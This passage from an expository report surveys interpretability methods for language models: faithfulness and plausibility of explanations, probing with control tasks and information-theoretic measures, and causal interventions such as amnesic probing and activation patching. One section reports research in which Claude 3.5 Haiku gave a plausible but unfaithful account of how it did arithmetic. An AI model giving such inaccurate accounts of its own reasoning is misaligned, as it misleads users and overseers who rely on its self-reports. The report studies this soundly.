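# Interpretability Methods for Language Models: Their Use in Science and in User Trust

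## What explanations of language models are for

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants, learn to do this from very large amounts of text, and nobody writes down the rules they end up following. Interpretability research tries to recover those rules by finding out what information a model holds partway through its computation, which of that information affects the output, and why the model produced one answer rather than another.

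Some researchers call the field "explainability" instead of "interpretability", and usage of the two words varies. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat them as synonyms. In much of the writing on "explainable AI", an interpretable model is one simple enough to read directly, such as a short decision tree, while explainability means constructing an account of an opaque model after the fact. For Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, an interpretability method extracts an insight about some mechanism in the system, and an explanation communicates that insight to somebody in terms the person can understand. In this report, "interpretability" names the whole field, and an "explanation" is any account of a model's behaviour that somebody can read, whether the reader is a researcher or a customer.

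### From text to next-token probabilities

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe step by step in *Speech and Language Processing*. English speakers continue the words "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", not "is". Given these words, a transformer first splits them into tokens, the units of its vocabulary. Common words are usually single tokens and rarer ones are split into pieces, but this example assumes that each of the five words is one token. Each token has an index in the vocabulary, which picks out a row of a large table called the embedding matrix. That row is a list of numbers, or vector. The simplest designs then add a second vector that encodes the token's position. At this stage, the vector for "cabinet" is the same as in any other sentence with "cabinet" in fifth place.

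The vectors now pass through a stack of layers, from 12 to 96 or more. Each layer takes in one vector per token and puts out one vector per token, of the same length. These vectors are the model's hidden states, also called activations or representations. The two main operations in a layer are attention and a feedforward network. For each token, attention compares a vector computed from that token with vectors computed from the token itself and each one before it, which gives a weight for each position. It then adds a weighted sum of information from those positions to the token's vector. The feedforward network then transforms each token's vector separately.

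In a left-to-right model, neither operation uses later tokens, so the hidden state for "keys" cannot depend on "cabinet". The model predicts the verb from the hidden state at "cabinet", but the information that the subject is plural enters the computation at "keys". Only attention moves information between positions, so for the model to predict "are" because of "keys", attention has to carry something about "keys" forward.

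After the last layer, the model multiplies the final hidden state of the last token by one more matrix, often the embedding matrix turned on its side. The result is a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

P(w) = exp(u(w)) / Σ exp(u(v))

Here u(w) is the score of token w, and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. To write text, the model picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats the procedure.

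Anyone who has a model's weights can print every number in its hidden states, but the numbers are hard to interpret because there are so many and they have no labels. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, has 126 layers and hidden states of 16,384 numbers each, so it produces about ten million numbers when it processes five tokens to predict the next word.

### Three uses of an explanation

In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) tested an older type of network, the LSTM, on sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". The verb has to agree with "keys", the head of the subject, but the nearer noun, "cabinet", is singular, and English allows any number of such nouns in between. A model that ignores sentence structure may therefore predict "is". Suppose a model nevertheless gives "are" a high probability, and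 somebody asks why. Whether an answer is good depends on what the person wants it for.

An interpretability researcher may want to claim that a model stores the subject's number in its hidden states and uses it to choose the verb. A correct verb is not enough evidence, because the model could have memorised the sentence, a stock example that appears in Jurafsky and Martin's textbook and elsewhere. Finding the subject's number in the hidden state is not enough either, since a network can hold information that it never uses. The researcher has to change that information and see whether the verb changes with it.

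Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, studied six models, from GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) to a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion. In the later layers of each, he found a single direction in the last token's hidden state that tracked whether the subject was singular or plural. He measured the chance that a model favours plural verbs more after a plural subject than after a singular one, so guessing would score 0.5. When he kept only that direction, the models still scored at least 0.91. They scored at most 0.25 when he removed it and at most 0.10 when he reversed it. On the prompt "The key next to the cabinets", reversing it lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. This is good evidence that the models use that direction to choose the verb. It doesn't show how they identify "key" rather than "cabinets"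 as the subject, which is arguably the more interesting half of the problem.

A linguist may want to use a language model to support at least two different claims about human language. One is that a learner could pick up subject–verb agreement from text alone. A model's success is direct evidence for this if the model isn't relying on a shortcut, such as agreeing with the first noun. "The keys to the cabinet" can't rule out that shortcut because the first noun is also the subject, so the linguist needs phrases like "Behind the cabinets, the key", where it isn't. The other claim is that speakers work out agreement in the same way as the model. This requires data from people, such as their errors or reading times, and a reason to think that similar behaviour comes from similar computation. Such a reason is hard to find. Schiffman trained three tiny transformers on the same artificial task from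 different random starting points, and all three reached nearly the best possible accuracy with weights that bore almost no resemblance to one another. The information in their hidden states did match closely once he allowed for a change of coordinates, so how similar two systems are depends on the level at which they are compared. A model and a brain could differ far more than these three copies of one small network.

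Then there is the person who has to decide whether to rely on an answer. Imagine a copy editor, unsure of her English, who asks a chatbot about "The keys to the cabinet is on the table". The reply is that "is" should be "are", because the subject is the plural "keys". She has no need to hear about directions in hidden states. She needs help in telling good corrections from bad ones, and an explanation that sounds just as convincing when the correction is wrong gives her none. The evidence here has to come from users: whether editors who see explanations accept more of the right corrections, and reject more of the wrong ones, than editors who see only the answer. (Researchers often describe the aim as trust, a word with several definitions of its own.)

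### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model produced its output. Plausibility is how convincing and understandable the explanation is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg criticized many authors in 2020 for conflating the two or not saying which one they were measuring. The distinction is now standard. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists them as the two usual perspectives for evaluation and notes that a plausible explanation does not have to be correct or faithful to the model.

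Plausibility also varies with the audience. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a diagnosis explained in technical vocabulary, which may persuade a lay reader but not a doctor, who spots the flawed reasoning at once.

An explanation is useful if it helps somebody do something. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) calls this utility and treats it as a third dimension beside the other two, measured by whether users reach a goal such as a more accurate decision. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to research findings. They call a finding actionable if it leads people to make decisions outside interpretability that they would not otherwise have made. They grade it by how precisely it specifies the action and how well anyone has tested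 that the action works. Much of the field falls short of this standard. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submissions had at least one reviewer who flagged them as not actionable enough.

An explanation can be plausible without being faithful to the model's computation, as Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) shows. Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps, and found two parallel paths. One estimates the sum, the other works out its last digit exactly, and together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model produced a description of the method taught in school, adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1. The description is plausible and the arithmetic is correct, but it does not match the computation the researchers found. This finding depends on their tracing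 method, which Anthropic says captures only a fraction of the total computation and may introduce artefacts. A carrying step in the untraced part cannot be ruled out, although the two paths they found look nothing like the school method.

A mismatch between a model's explanation and its actual reasoning is harmless when the model is adding numbers, but it can matter in court. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may give legal weight to reasons that played no part in the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this possibly the worst case, worse than an explanation that nobody believes.

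They also use an invented system that highlights words in the input to show that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. The system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon find the highlighted content words more convincing, so they trust the model more when it is right and make better decisions. Yet every highlight misrepresents what influenced the model. A user study therefore cannot establish faithfulness, however well the users do. Asking people to rate explanations cannot establish it either, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

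It is less settled whether a person making a decision needs a faithful explanation at all. Herrewijnen and colleagues write that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, but in the same paper they recommend treating a model's account of its own answer as an argument for a human to weigh, and not as a report of how the model reached it. These positions conflict, and the best way to resolve them is probably to ask what the person can check. The copy editor can look up the agreement rule in a grammar book, and if the rule supports the correction, it hardly matters how the chatbot arrived at it. The judge cannot look up whether the defendant's postcode drove the prediction, so only a faithful explanation can answer that question.

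### Faithfulness in degrees

Jacovi and Goldberg noticed that researchers tend to call an explanation method unfaithful once someone constructs a case in which it misdescribes the model. They expect this to happen to every method, because an explanation only approximates the model's reasoning. An approximation loses information, so among the vast number of possible inputs there must be some on which the explanation and the model diverge. A yes-or-no standard of faithfulness therefore rejects every method and gives no guidance on which to use.

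The argument is a little hasty, because an explanation can leave things out without being wrong. For example, "The verb depends on the number of the subject" omits nearly everything about a network but could in principle hold for every sentence. The published failures they cite, which cover attention weights, saliency scores and other methods, support their view better.

They propose asking how faithful an explanation is, and where. A method might be faithful enough for one model and task, such as classifying the sentiment of film reviews, but not for question answering. It might also be reliable only in some regions of the input space, or only on some individual inputs. For the agreement example, one would ask on which sentences "the model matches the verb to the subject" describes the actual computation. The description might hold when one noun separates the subject from the verb but fail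 when four do.

The graded view still lacks an agreed scale. Jacovi and Goldberg left the formal definition as a challenge to the field, and six years later Sun describes faithfulness as an open validation problem. Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers use indirect tests that rest on different assumptions. Sun and her co-authors optimised models to score better on particular tests of chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Higher scores on one test did not consistently bring higher scores on the others, so calling an explanation "fairly faithful" means little without naming the test.

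### Who explanations are made for

Calderon and Reichart group the reasons for wanting explanations by who wants them. Developers want to know why a model fails and how to fix it. Businesses, regulators and end-users want sound decisions, compliance with the law and grounds for trust. Scientists want to use models to learn about language, the mind or society, and society at large has an interest in whether these systems are fair and safe. The word "explanation" therefore covers quite different needs. For example, a regulator may only need to know that a model performs equally well for two groups of people, which does not require knowing the cause of any single decision.

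The two authors retrieved 14,676 papers to see what these groups get in practice, and used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google language model, to select and label the relevant ones. That left 2,009 papers, mostly from the decade to 2024. A manual check of 100 papers confirmed more than 90% of the labels.

One of the labels separates local explanations, which concern a single output, from global ones, which concern a model's behaviour across all its inputs. In healthcare, 66.5% of the papers used local explanations, which fits a field where doctors treat one patient at a time. In neuroscience, 75% used global ones. In the social sciences, 42.3% used global ones, almost exactly the same share as in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds the models. This figure does not support Calderon and Reichart's claim that social scientists also prefer global explanations.

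Papers on how a model's internal components work were about five times as common in NLP as in other fields. Outside NLP, researchers who used large language models often turned to explanations in plain language, usually written by the model itself. Such explanations appeared in 48.7% of these researchers' papers in 2023 and 2024, compared with 6.2% of papers that used other kinds of model.

Counts of papers are an imperfect guide to need because they record what researchers chose to publish, not what patients or regulators asked for. Calderon and Reichart attribute some of these choices to convenience, since popular methods come with software that is easy to install and asking a chatbot for its reasons takes one line of text. They are concerned by the rapid spread of model-written explanations because researchers still dispute whether such explanations are faithful. They believe a faithful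 explanation must rest on causal evidence. Methods that provide such evidence appeared in 5.2% of the NLP papers and 1.9% of those from other fields.

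## Probing: reading information from hidden states

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of a text, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's hidden states. The probe is separate from the model and only reads what the model has computed. If it predicts the property well on new text, the hidden states carry information about that property. Probing doesn't provide the causal evidence that Calderon and Reichart ask for, but it takes little compute and works for almost any property that people can label. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, describe such classifiers as by far the most common way to probe a network.

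### How a probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's hidden state just before the verb encodes the subject's grammatical number. She collects several thousand sentence openings, such as "The keys to the cabinet", and labels each one "singular" or "plural" according to its subject. She runs every opening through the model without changing its weights and saves the last token's hidden state at one layer. Each opening is now represented by a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, paired with its label.

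She trains the probe on part of this collection. The simplest kind is linear: it multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and converts the total into a probability:

P(plural) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

For a property with more than two values, the probe computes one weighted sum per value and applies softmax. The usual alternative is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which passes h through one or more intermediate layers and can detect patterns that a weighted sum cannot express.

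Finally, she measures the probe's accuracy on openings she kept out of its training. If "keys" appears in both the training and test openings, the probe can learn to associate traces of that word with the label "plural" and score well without having found any general sign of number. She also needs a baseline for the score, because if 70% of the subjects are singular, a classifier that always answers "singular" is right 70% of the time.

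Detecting small differences in accuracy between probes requires a lot of data. Using a cautious worst-case bound, Zhu and colleagues estimate that it takes about 40,000 training examples to distinguish two linear probes whose accuracies differ by ten points when each hidden state has 4,096 numbers.

### Parts of speech and parse trees

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the field, traces the method to two studies from 2015 that trained classifiers on fixed word vectors. Researchers soon applied it to hidden states, and parts of speech became a standard test. "Blind" is an adjective in "love is blind" and a verb in "greed can blind love", so a hidden state that distinguishes the two must contain information about the surrounding words.

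*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) probed ELMo, an LSTM language model. It used the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences in which linguists have labeled each word with one of 45 part-of-speech tags. A linear probe on ELMo's first layer chose the right tag for 97.2% of words, although ELMo had learned from untagged text.

A parse tree is harder to probe for, because it relates all the words of a sentence to one another. In a dependency tree, each word except the root links to the word it depends on, and the distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* (2019), a blog post about the method described next, uses the sentence "The chef who went to the store was out of food". "Chef" is one link away from "was", while "store" is four links away, although it is next to "was"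 in the sentence. The distances between all pairs of words are enough to rebuild the tree, except for the direction of the links, because any two words at distance 1 are linked.

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether hidden states reproduce these distances. Their structural probe consists of a single learned matrix B, which defines a squared distance between words i and j:

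d(i, j)² = (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))ᵀ (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))

The probe subtracts one word's hidden state from another's, multiplies the difference by B and sums the squares of the resulting numbers to get a squared distance. Training adjusts B, which is the same for every sentence, until the squared distances are as close as possible to the tree distances in sentences that people have parsed. For a new sentence, the researchers compute the distance between every pair of words and find the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the words at the smallest total distance. They then count how many of those links are correct.

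The probe recovered 82.5% of the links at the best layer of BERT-large, a transformer from Google, and 77.0% on ELMo. Linking each word to the next one gets 48.9%. The strongest baseline, ELMo's context-free word vectors passed through an LSTM layer with random weights, reached 59.8%. Restricting B's output to 64 or 128 dimensions, out of 1,024, did not reduce the probe's accuracy. These results are good evidence that distances in part of the hidden-state space approximate distances in parse trees.

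The exact percentage is less meaningful because it depends on how researchers train the probe. In *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) kept the same distance formula and number of parameters, but trained B to produce the right tree instead of the right distance for every pair. On a multilingual version of BERT, their parser found more correct links than the structural probe in seven of nine languages, by 11.1 points in English. The structural probe scored higher in all nine on a second measure, the correlation between predicted and true distances. Each method did better on roughly what it was trained to do, so a low score may mean only that the probe was trained on the wrong objective.

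### When the probe learns the task itself

A high score can also mislead. The word "keys" is usually easy to identify from its hidden state. Given enough labelled examples, a large probe can identify each word and memorise the tag that goes with it. This works well because most words have one usual tag, but the probe's accuracy then reflects what it learned from the labels more than how the model organises language.

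To find out how much a probe can memorise, Hewitt and Liang gave it a control task. They assigned every word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn so that each tag stayed about as frequent as before. If "cabinet" happens to draw "adverb", then every occurrence of "cabinet" counts as an adverb, whatever the sentence. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, because the researchers made them up afterwards. The probe can get them right only by recognising the word and remembering its tag, apart from lucky guesses. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

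selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

For example, suppose one probe scores 95% accuracy on real tags and 90% on random ones, while a smaller probe scores 92% and 60%. Their selectivities are 5 and 32 points. The first probe learns random tags almost as well as real ones, so memorisation could account for most of its 95%. The smaller probe is much worse at memorising but still gets 92% of the real tags right, so it probably relies on something in the hidden states that nouns share with other nouns and verbs with other verbs. Its score is therefore better evidence about the model, even though it is three points lower.

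The actual ELMo results showed the same pattern. The linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. An MLP with 1,000 intermediate units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Reducing the MLP to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, but it did not reliably raise selectivity.

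ELMo's first two layers also ranked differently on accuracy and selectivity. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe to memorise.

Under that explanation, the control score depends on the hidden states as well as on the probe. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this in *Probing via Prompting* by replacing GPT-2's trained weights with random ones. A linear probe's accuracy on random tags fell from 48.8% to 35.8%, and an MLP's from 69.6% to 45.7%. If random tags measured only the probe's own capacity, changing the hidden states should not have affected accuracy.

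They also tried a method without a separate classifier. It adds the word in question to the end of the sentence and puts 200 learned vectors in front. GPT-2 then chooses among new tokens that stand for the tags. This method had the lowest selectivity of the three on the trained model, which suggests it memorises a lot. But on the untrained model it got 13.1% of the real tags right, barely more than the 12.6% from always guessing the most common tag, which suggests it learns very little by itself. The two checks contradict each other. Selectivity is probably safest for comparing different probes on the same hidden states, and riskier for comparing layers or models.

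Control tasks also apply to fewer properties than plain probes do. Belinkov points out that they suit properties of individual words, but that it is less clear how to build one for a property of a whole sentence.

### Baselines, code length and mutual information

The simplest alternative keeps the real labels but replaces the hidden states with random vectors or those of an untrained network. This shows how well the probe can do without anything the model learned. Li and colleagues' MLP scored 94.0% on real tags with trained GPT-2 and 47.9% with random weights. The gap can be smaller. Voita and Titov (2020) note in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* that earlier researchers had to shrink the probe or its training set before accuracy clearly separated trained models from random baselines. Their method accounts for probe size and the amount of data, so researchers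 don't have to tune either by hand.

Probing can be treated as sending a message. Alice has the hidden states and the tags, Bob has only the hidden states, and Alice wants to send him the tags in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe, and it gives the correct tag probability p, sending that tag takes −log₂ p bits. A correct tag with probability 0.99 takes about 0.01 bits, compared with about 5.5 bits if all 45 tags are equally likely. But Bob does not start with a trained probe, so the message also has to supply the information he needs to get one.

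In the online version of the code, Alice sends the first 0.1% of the tags without any help from a probe. She and Bob each train the same probe on those tags, use it to encode the next block, retrain it on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the tags. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(next block of tags | hidden states)

where t₁ is the number of tags in the first block, K is the number of possible tags, and pᵢ is the probability that the probe gives after i rounds of training. If the tags follow a clear pattern in the hidden states, the probe finds it early and the rest of the message is short. A second version, the variational code, adds the bits needed to describe the probe's weights. The two gave similar results.

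Voita and Titov repeated the ELMo experiment with a large MLP. The code lengths below, in thousands of bits, come from the variational version. Layer 0 holds the word vectors before ELMo adds context.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
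| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

At layer 1, the accuracies are less than six points apart, but the random tags take more than five times as many bits. At layer 0, accuracy is higher for the random tags than for the real ones, presumably because a vector without context cannot separate the adjective "blind" from the verb, while a random tag never depends on context. The real tags still have the shorter code there. However, code length does not settle which layer represents parts of speech best, because the real tags have their shortest code at layer 1 but selectivity is highest at layer 2. Code length reflects how easy the tags are to read, and selectivity reflects how much better the probe does on them than on the random tags.

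Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the preference for small probes altogether. They define the goal of probing as estimating mutual information, the amount by which a hidden state R reduces uncertainty about a tag T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag, in bits, before anyone sees the hidden state, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. No probe can have an average cross-entropy per tag below H(T | R), so a probe's cross-entropy gives an upper limit on the remaining uncertainty and a lower limit on the mutual information. A better probe gives a closer estimate. On this view, researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however large, and should not penalise memorisation, because it is part of knowing a language.

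They then undermine the goal they have just defined. A model with fixed weights computes its hidden states R from the sentence S alone. This computation can lose information about the tags T but cannot create any, so I(T; R) cannot exceed I(T; S). If no two sentences produce exactly the same hidden states, which is almost certain when the states are long lists of real numbers, one can in principle recover the sentence from them, so no information is lost and the two quantities are equal. A perfect probe would therefore give the same result for BERT as for an untrained network that keeps sentences distinct. It would measure a property of English, which is how far the words of a sentence determine their parts of speech.

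The proof is sound, but it shows mainly that mutual information is the wrong quantity for most purposes. An encrypted letter contains as much information as the original, yet someone without the key cannot read it. Most researchers want to know whether a model has put information into a form that is easy to extract. Pimentel and colleagues accept this interpretation and ask for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction. Voita and Titov's code length arguably comes closest, since the code is longer when a pattern takes more data or a more complicated probe to find.

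Pimentel and colleagues' experiments also show how far real probes are from perfect ones. They compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context, in eleven languages. In theory BERT's hidden states cannot contain less information than the words alone, but the estimated information about parts of speech was higher for BERT in only five languages. The shortfall in the others must come from limited data and imperfect probes. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits initially, 0.39 given the fastText vector and 0.23 given BERT's hidden state. Most of the information about parts of speech is available from the word itself, so a figure like ELMo's 97.2% is weaker evidence of sensitivity to context than it seems. Labels for grammatical relations, such as subject or object, depend more on context, and there BERT did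 better than fastText in all eleven languages.

### Information that a model holds but does not use

Even a well-controlled probe cannot show whether the model uses the information that the probe finds. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) tested this by training models on a task for which verb tense was useless. The task was to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. From a dataset of 392,702 sentence pairs, the researchers selected 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Since tense never varied, it could not help distinguish the three answers. For comparison, they trained other models on the same number of ordinary pairs, where tense varied.

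They then probed both groups for tense, with no overlap between the tense-carrying words in the probe's training and test sentences. With one LSTM-based design, the probe scored 82.8% on the model trained only on the past tense and 82.9% on the ordinary one, against a chance level of 50%. For subject number, the scores were 78.8% and 79.5%. A researcher could not tell from these scores alone which model needed to track the property.

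Much of the information came from the models' initial word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. When models trained on the full dataset started from random word vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. But the pretrained vectors explained only part of the result, because the past-tense and ordinary models still scored about the same as each other when both started from random vectors.

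In a further test, Ravichander and colleagues had models decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" at random into half the strings, where it had no bearing on the answer. A probe could still detect the "c" with accuracy well above chance. Models with smaller hidden states retained less of this information, so networks probably keep irrelevant information partly because they have spare capacity.

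These results leave open whether ordinary models use tense, because a probe can be accurate either way. The networks were simpler than today's transformers, but the problem applies to any architecture, since a probe's score is calculated without the model's output. Testing whether a model uses the information requires an experiment like Schiffman's, which altered the hidden states.

### Probing a chain of thought

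Current work applies the same controls to very different properties. In their November paper *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) probed the hidden states that Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B compute while writing out their reasoning. They used 9,120 questions from 25 tasks, including arithmetic, logic puzzles and film recommendations.

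To label each hidden state, the researchers ran the same question again with an instruction to answer immediately, and copied the hidden state from the chain of thought into this second run. If the model then answered correctly, they labelled the state "recovering", and otherwise "failed". On average, 17% of Llama's states and 28% of Qwen's were recovering. They then trained a linear probe to predict the label from the hidden state alone. Neighbouring states in a chain resemble each other, so they split the data by question to avoid testing a probe on a chain used to train it.

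They report AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random recovering state higher than a random failed one. Guessing gives 0.5. The average across tasks was 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen. Results varied widely between tasks, and Qwen's probe reached only 0.52 on one set of questions about causes. Qwen's probes were generally weaker on yes-or-no tasks, perhaps because a lucky guess after copying also counts as a recovery.

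The obvious shortcut here is position. Earlier states in a chain recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could work out where a state came from and bet on the early ones. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained control probes on two sets of altered labels to measure this:

- **Origin control:** every state at a given position in the chain gets the same random label. This is Hewitt and Liang's design with positions in place of words, and it measures how well a probe can memorise arbitrary labels by position. The control probes averaged 0.62 for Llama and 0.60 for Qwen, so the real probes had selectivities of 0.22 and 0.20.
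- **Within-position control:** the researchers shuffle the real labels among the states at each position. Each position keeps its success rate, but which question's state succeeded becomes random. The control probes averaged only 0.55 and 0.53, for selectivities of 0.28 and 0.26.

The second control is more informative because it shows that a probe does not do very well using only the actual differences between positions. The real probes did better than this control on all 25 tasks for both models. Something in the hidden states other than position therefore distinguishes the states that lead to a correct answer.

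A probe's weights define a direction in hidden-state space, but that direction need not point from one group towards the other, because a classifier may give weight to some numbers only to cancel noise in others. Mehrafarin and Konstas found that the weights mostly did not point that way. The weights were also less stable than the difference between the two groups' averages when the researchers changed the training questions. In their next experiment, they altered the model's hidden states to see whether its answers improved, using the averages instead of the probe's weights.

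## Interventions: testing which information the model uses

In an intervention, researchers change a model's hidden states while it processes a text, let the remaining layers run as usual, and compare the new output with the original. If the output changes, the original output depended on something in those hidden states, which a probe's accuracy can't establish. Researchers can erase a property from the hidden states, swap in an activation from another text, or swap only the part of an activation that lies along one direction. These methods test slightly different things, and all of them can give misleading results.

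### Erasing a property

Amnesic probing removes a property from the hidden states and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied it to BERT, which predicts a word from the words on both sides of it. The method starts like ordinary probing, with labelled hidden states and a linear probe. The probe's weights define one or more directions, and the researchers subtract from every hidden state h its component along each of them. For a single direction, given by a vector a of length one, the result is

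h′ = h − (h·a)a

If h = (1, 2) and a = (1, 0), the new state is (0, 2). A second probe may still detect weaker traces of the property, so the researchers remove that probe's directions too. They repeat this until a new probe does hardly better than always guessing the most common label. BERT's output layer then predicts words from the altered states.

Deleting anything from a hidden state can hurt predictions, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly.

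| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words correct after erasure | Words correct after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place, etc.) | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
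| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probe accuracy did not predict how important a property was to the model. The probe for the start of a phrase scored 85.1%, against 59.3% for always guessing the most common label, yet erasing that information did no damage. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and damage was close to zero. Six properties are too few to estimate a correlation, so the result for phrase boundaries is more convincing.

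The result for grammatical relations is weaker than it looks, because removing a random 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's hidden states does almost as much damage as the targeted erasure. The researchers also gave the erased labels back as extra input and retrained the output layer. Accuracy recovered fully for the 12 part-of-speech tags but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so erasing grammatical relations had also removed other information.

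BERT did so well at first in this experiment because it could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, erasing the 12 tags lowered accuracy from 57.0% to 33.3%, while random removal lowered it only to 54.6%. Accuracy fell mostly on function words. It dropped from 78.0% to 4.3% on conjunctions, but only from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns. In some sentences, BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final". Erasing information about where phrases end now lowered accuracy by about one percentage point more than the random control did, and erasing information about where they start lowered it by about half a point more. It would therefore be too strong to say that BERT never uses phrase boundaries.

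The method also erases only what a linear probe can find. A property may survive in another form. Elazar and colleagues sometimes found that probes on later layers could read a property they had erased from an earlier layer.

### Swapping activations between two texts

Erasure tests what happens when information is missing, while activation patching supplies different information and tests whether the output changes to match. Patching needs a minimal pair, two texts that differ only in the property of interest, such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". One text is called the base and the other the source.

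The researcher runs the model on the source and saves the activation of one component at one token. She then runs the model on the base, replaces the matching activation with the saved one and lets the later layers continue. The component can be the whole hidden state, the output of a layer's attention or feedforward network, or a single attention head (one of several attention computations a layer runs in parallel). If the patch makes "are" more likely after "The key to the cabinet", the component carries information about grammatical number that affects the verb. Repeating the test for every layer and token shows how this information moves through the model. The procedure requires no training, which is one reason Kumon and Yanaka (2026) chose it to study grammar in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*.

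A common readout is the shift in log-odds between the two possible answers:

shift = log(p′(are) / p′(is)) − log(p(are) / p(is))

Here p is the probability before the intervention and p′ the probability after it. The formula also works for other interventions. When Schiffman reversed the number direction, the ratio of "are" to "is" rose from 0.06/0.51 to 0.75/0.01, for which the formula gives a shift of about 6.5. A shift of zero would mean the intervention did not affect the choice between the two verbs.

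Much patching research uses sentences such as "After Mary and John sat down, John passed the milk to", which should end in "Mary". Earlier work on GPT-2 Small found that some attention heads signal whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause, and that later heads use this signal to copy the other name. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the two names. If a patch transfers the signal, the model should answer "John" instead of "Mary".

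Replacing the last token's whole hidden state after layer 8 (counting from zero) made the model give the wrong name in 54.8% of cases, while replacing the activations inside that layer's feedforward network never did. The signal evidently passes through the hidden state there but not through the feedforward network.

### Swapping along one direction

Patching a whole component replaces everything in it, including information unrelated to the hypothesis. Patching smaller units doesn't necessarily solve this, because single neurons and attention heads tend to respond to several unrelated things (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). The relevant information may lie along a direction that combines many neurons.

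Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced, learns such a direction. In the one-dimensional version that Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, used on questions and relative clauses, the new hidden state is

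b + ((s − b)·a)a

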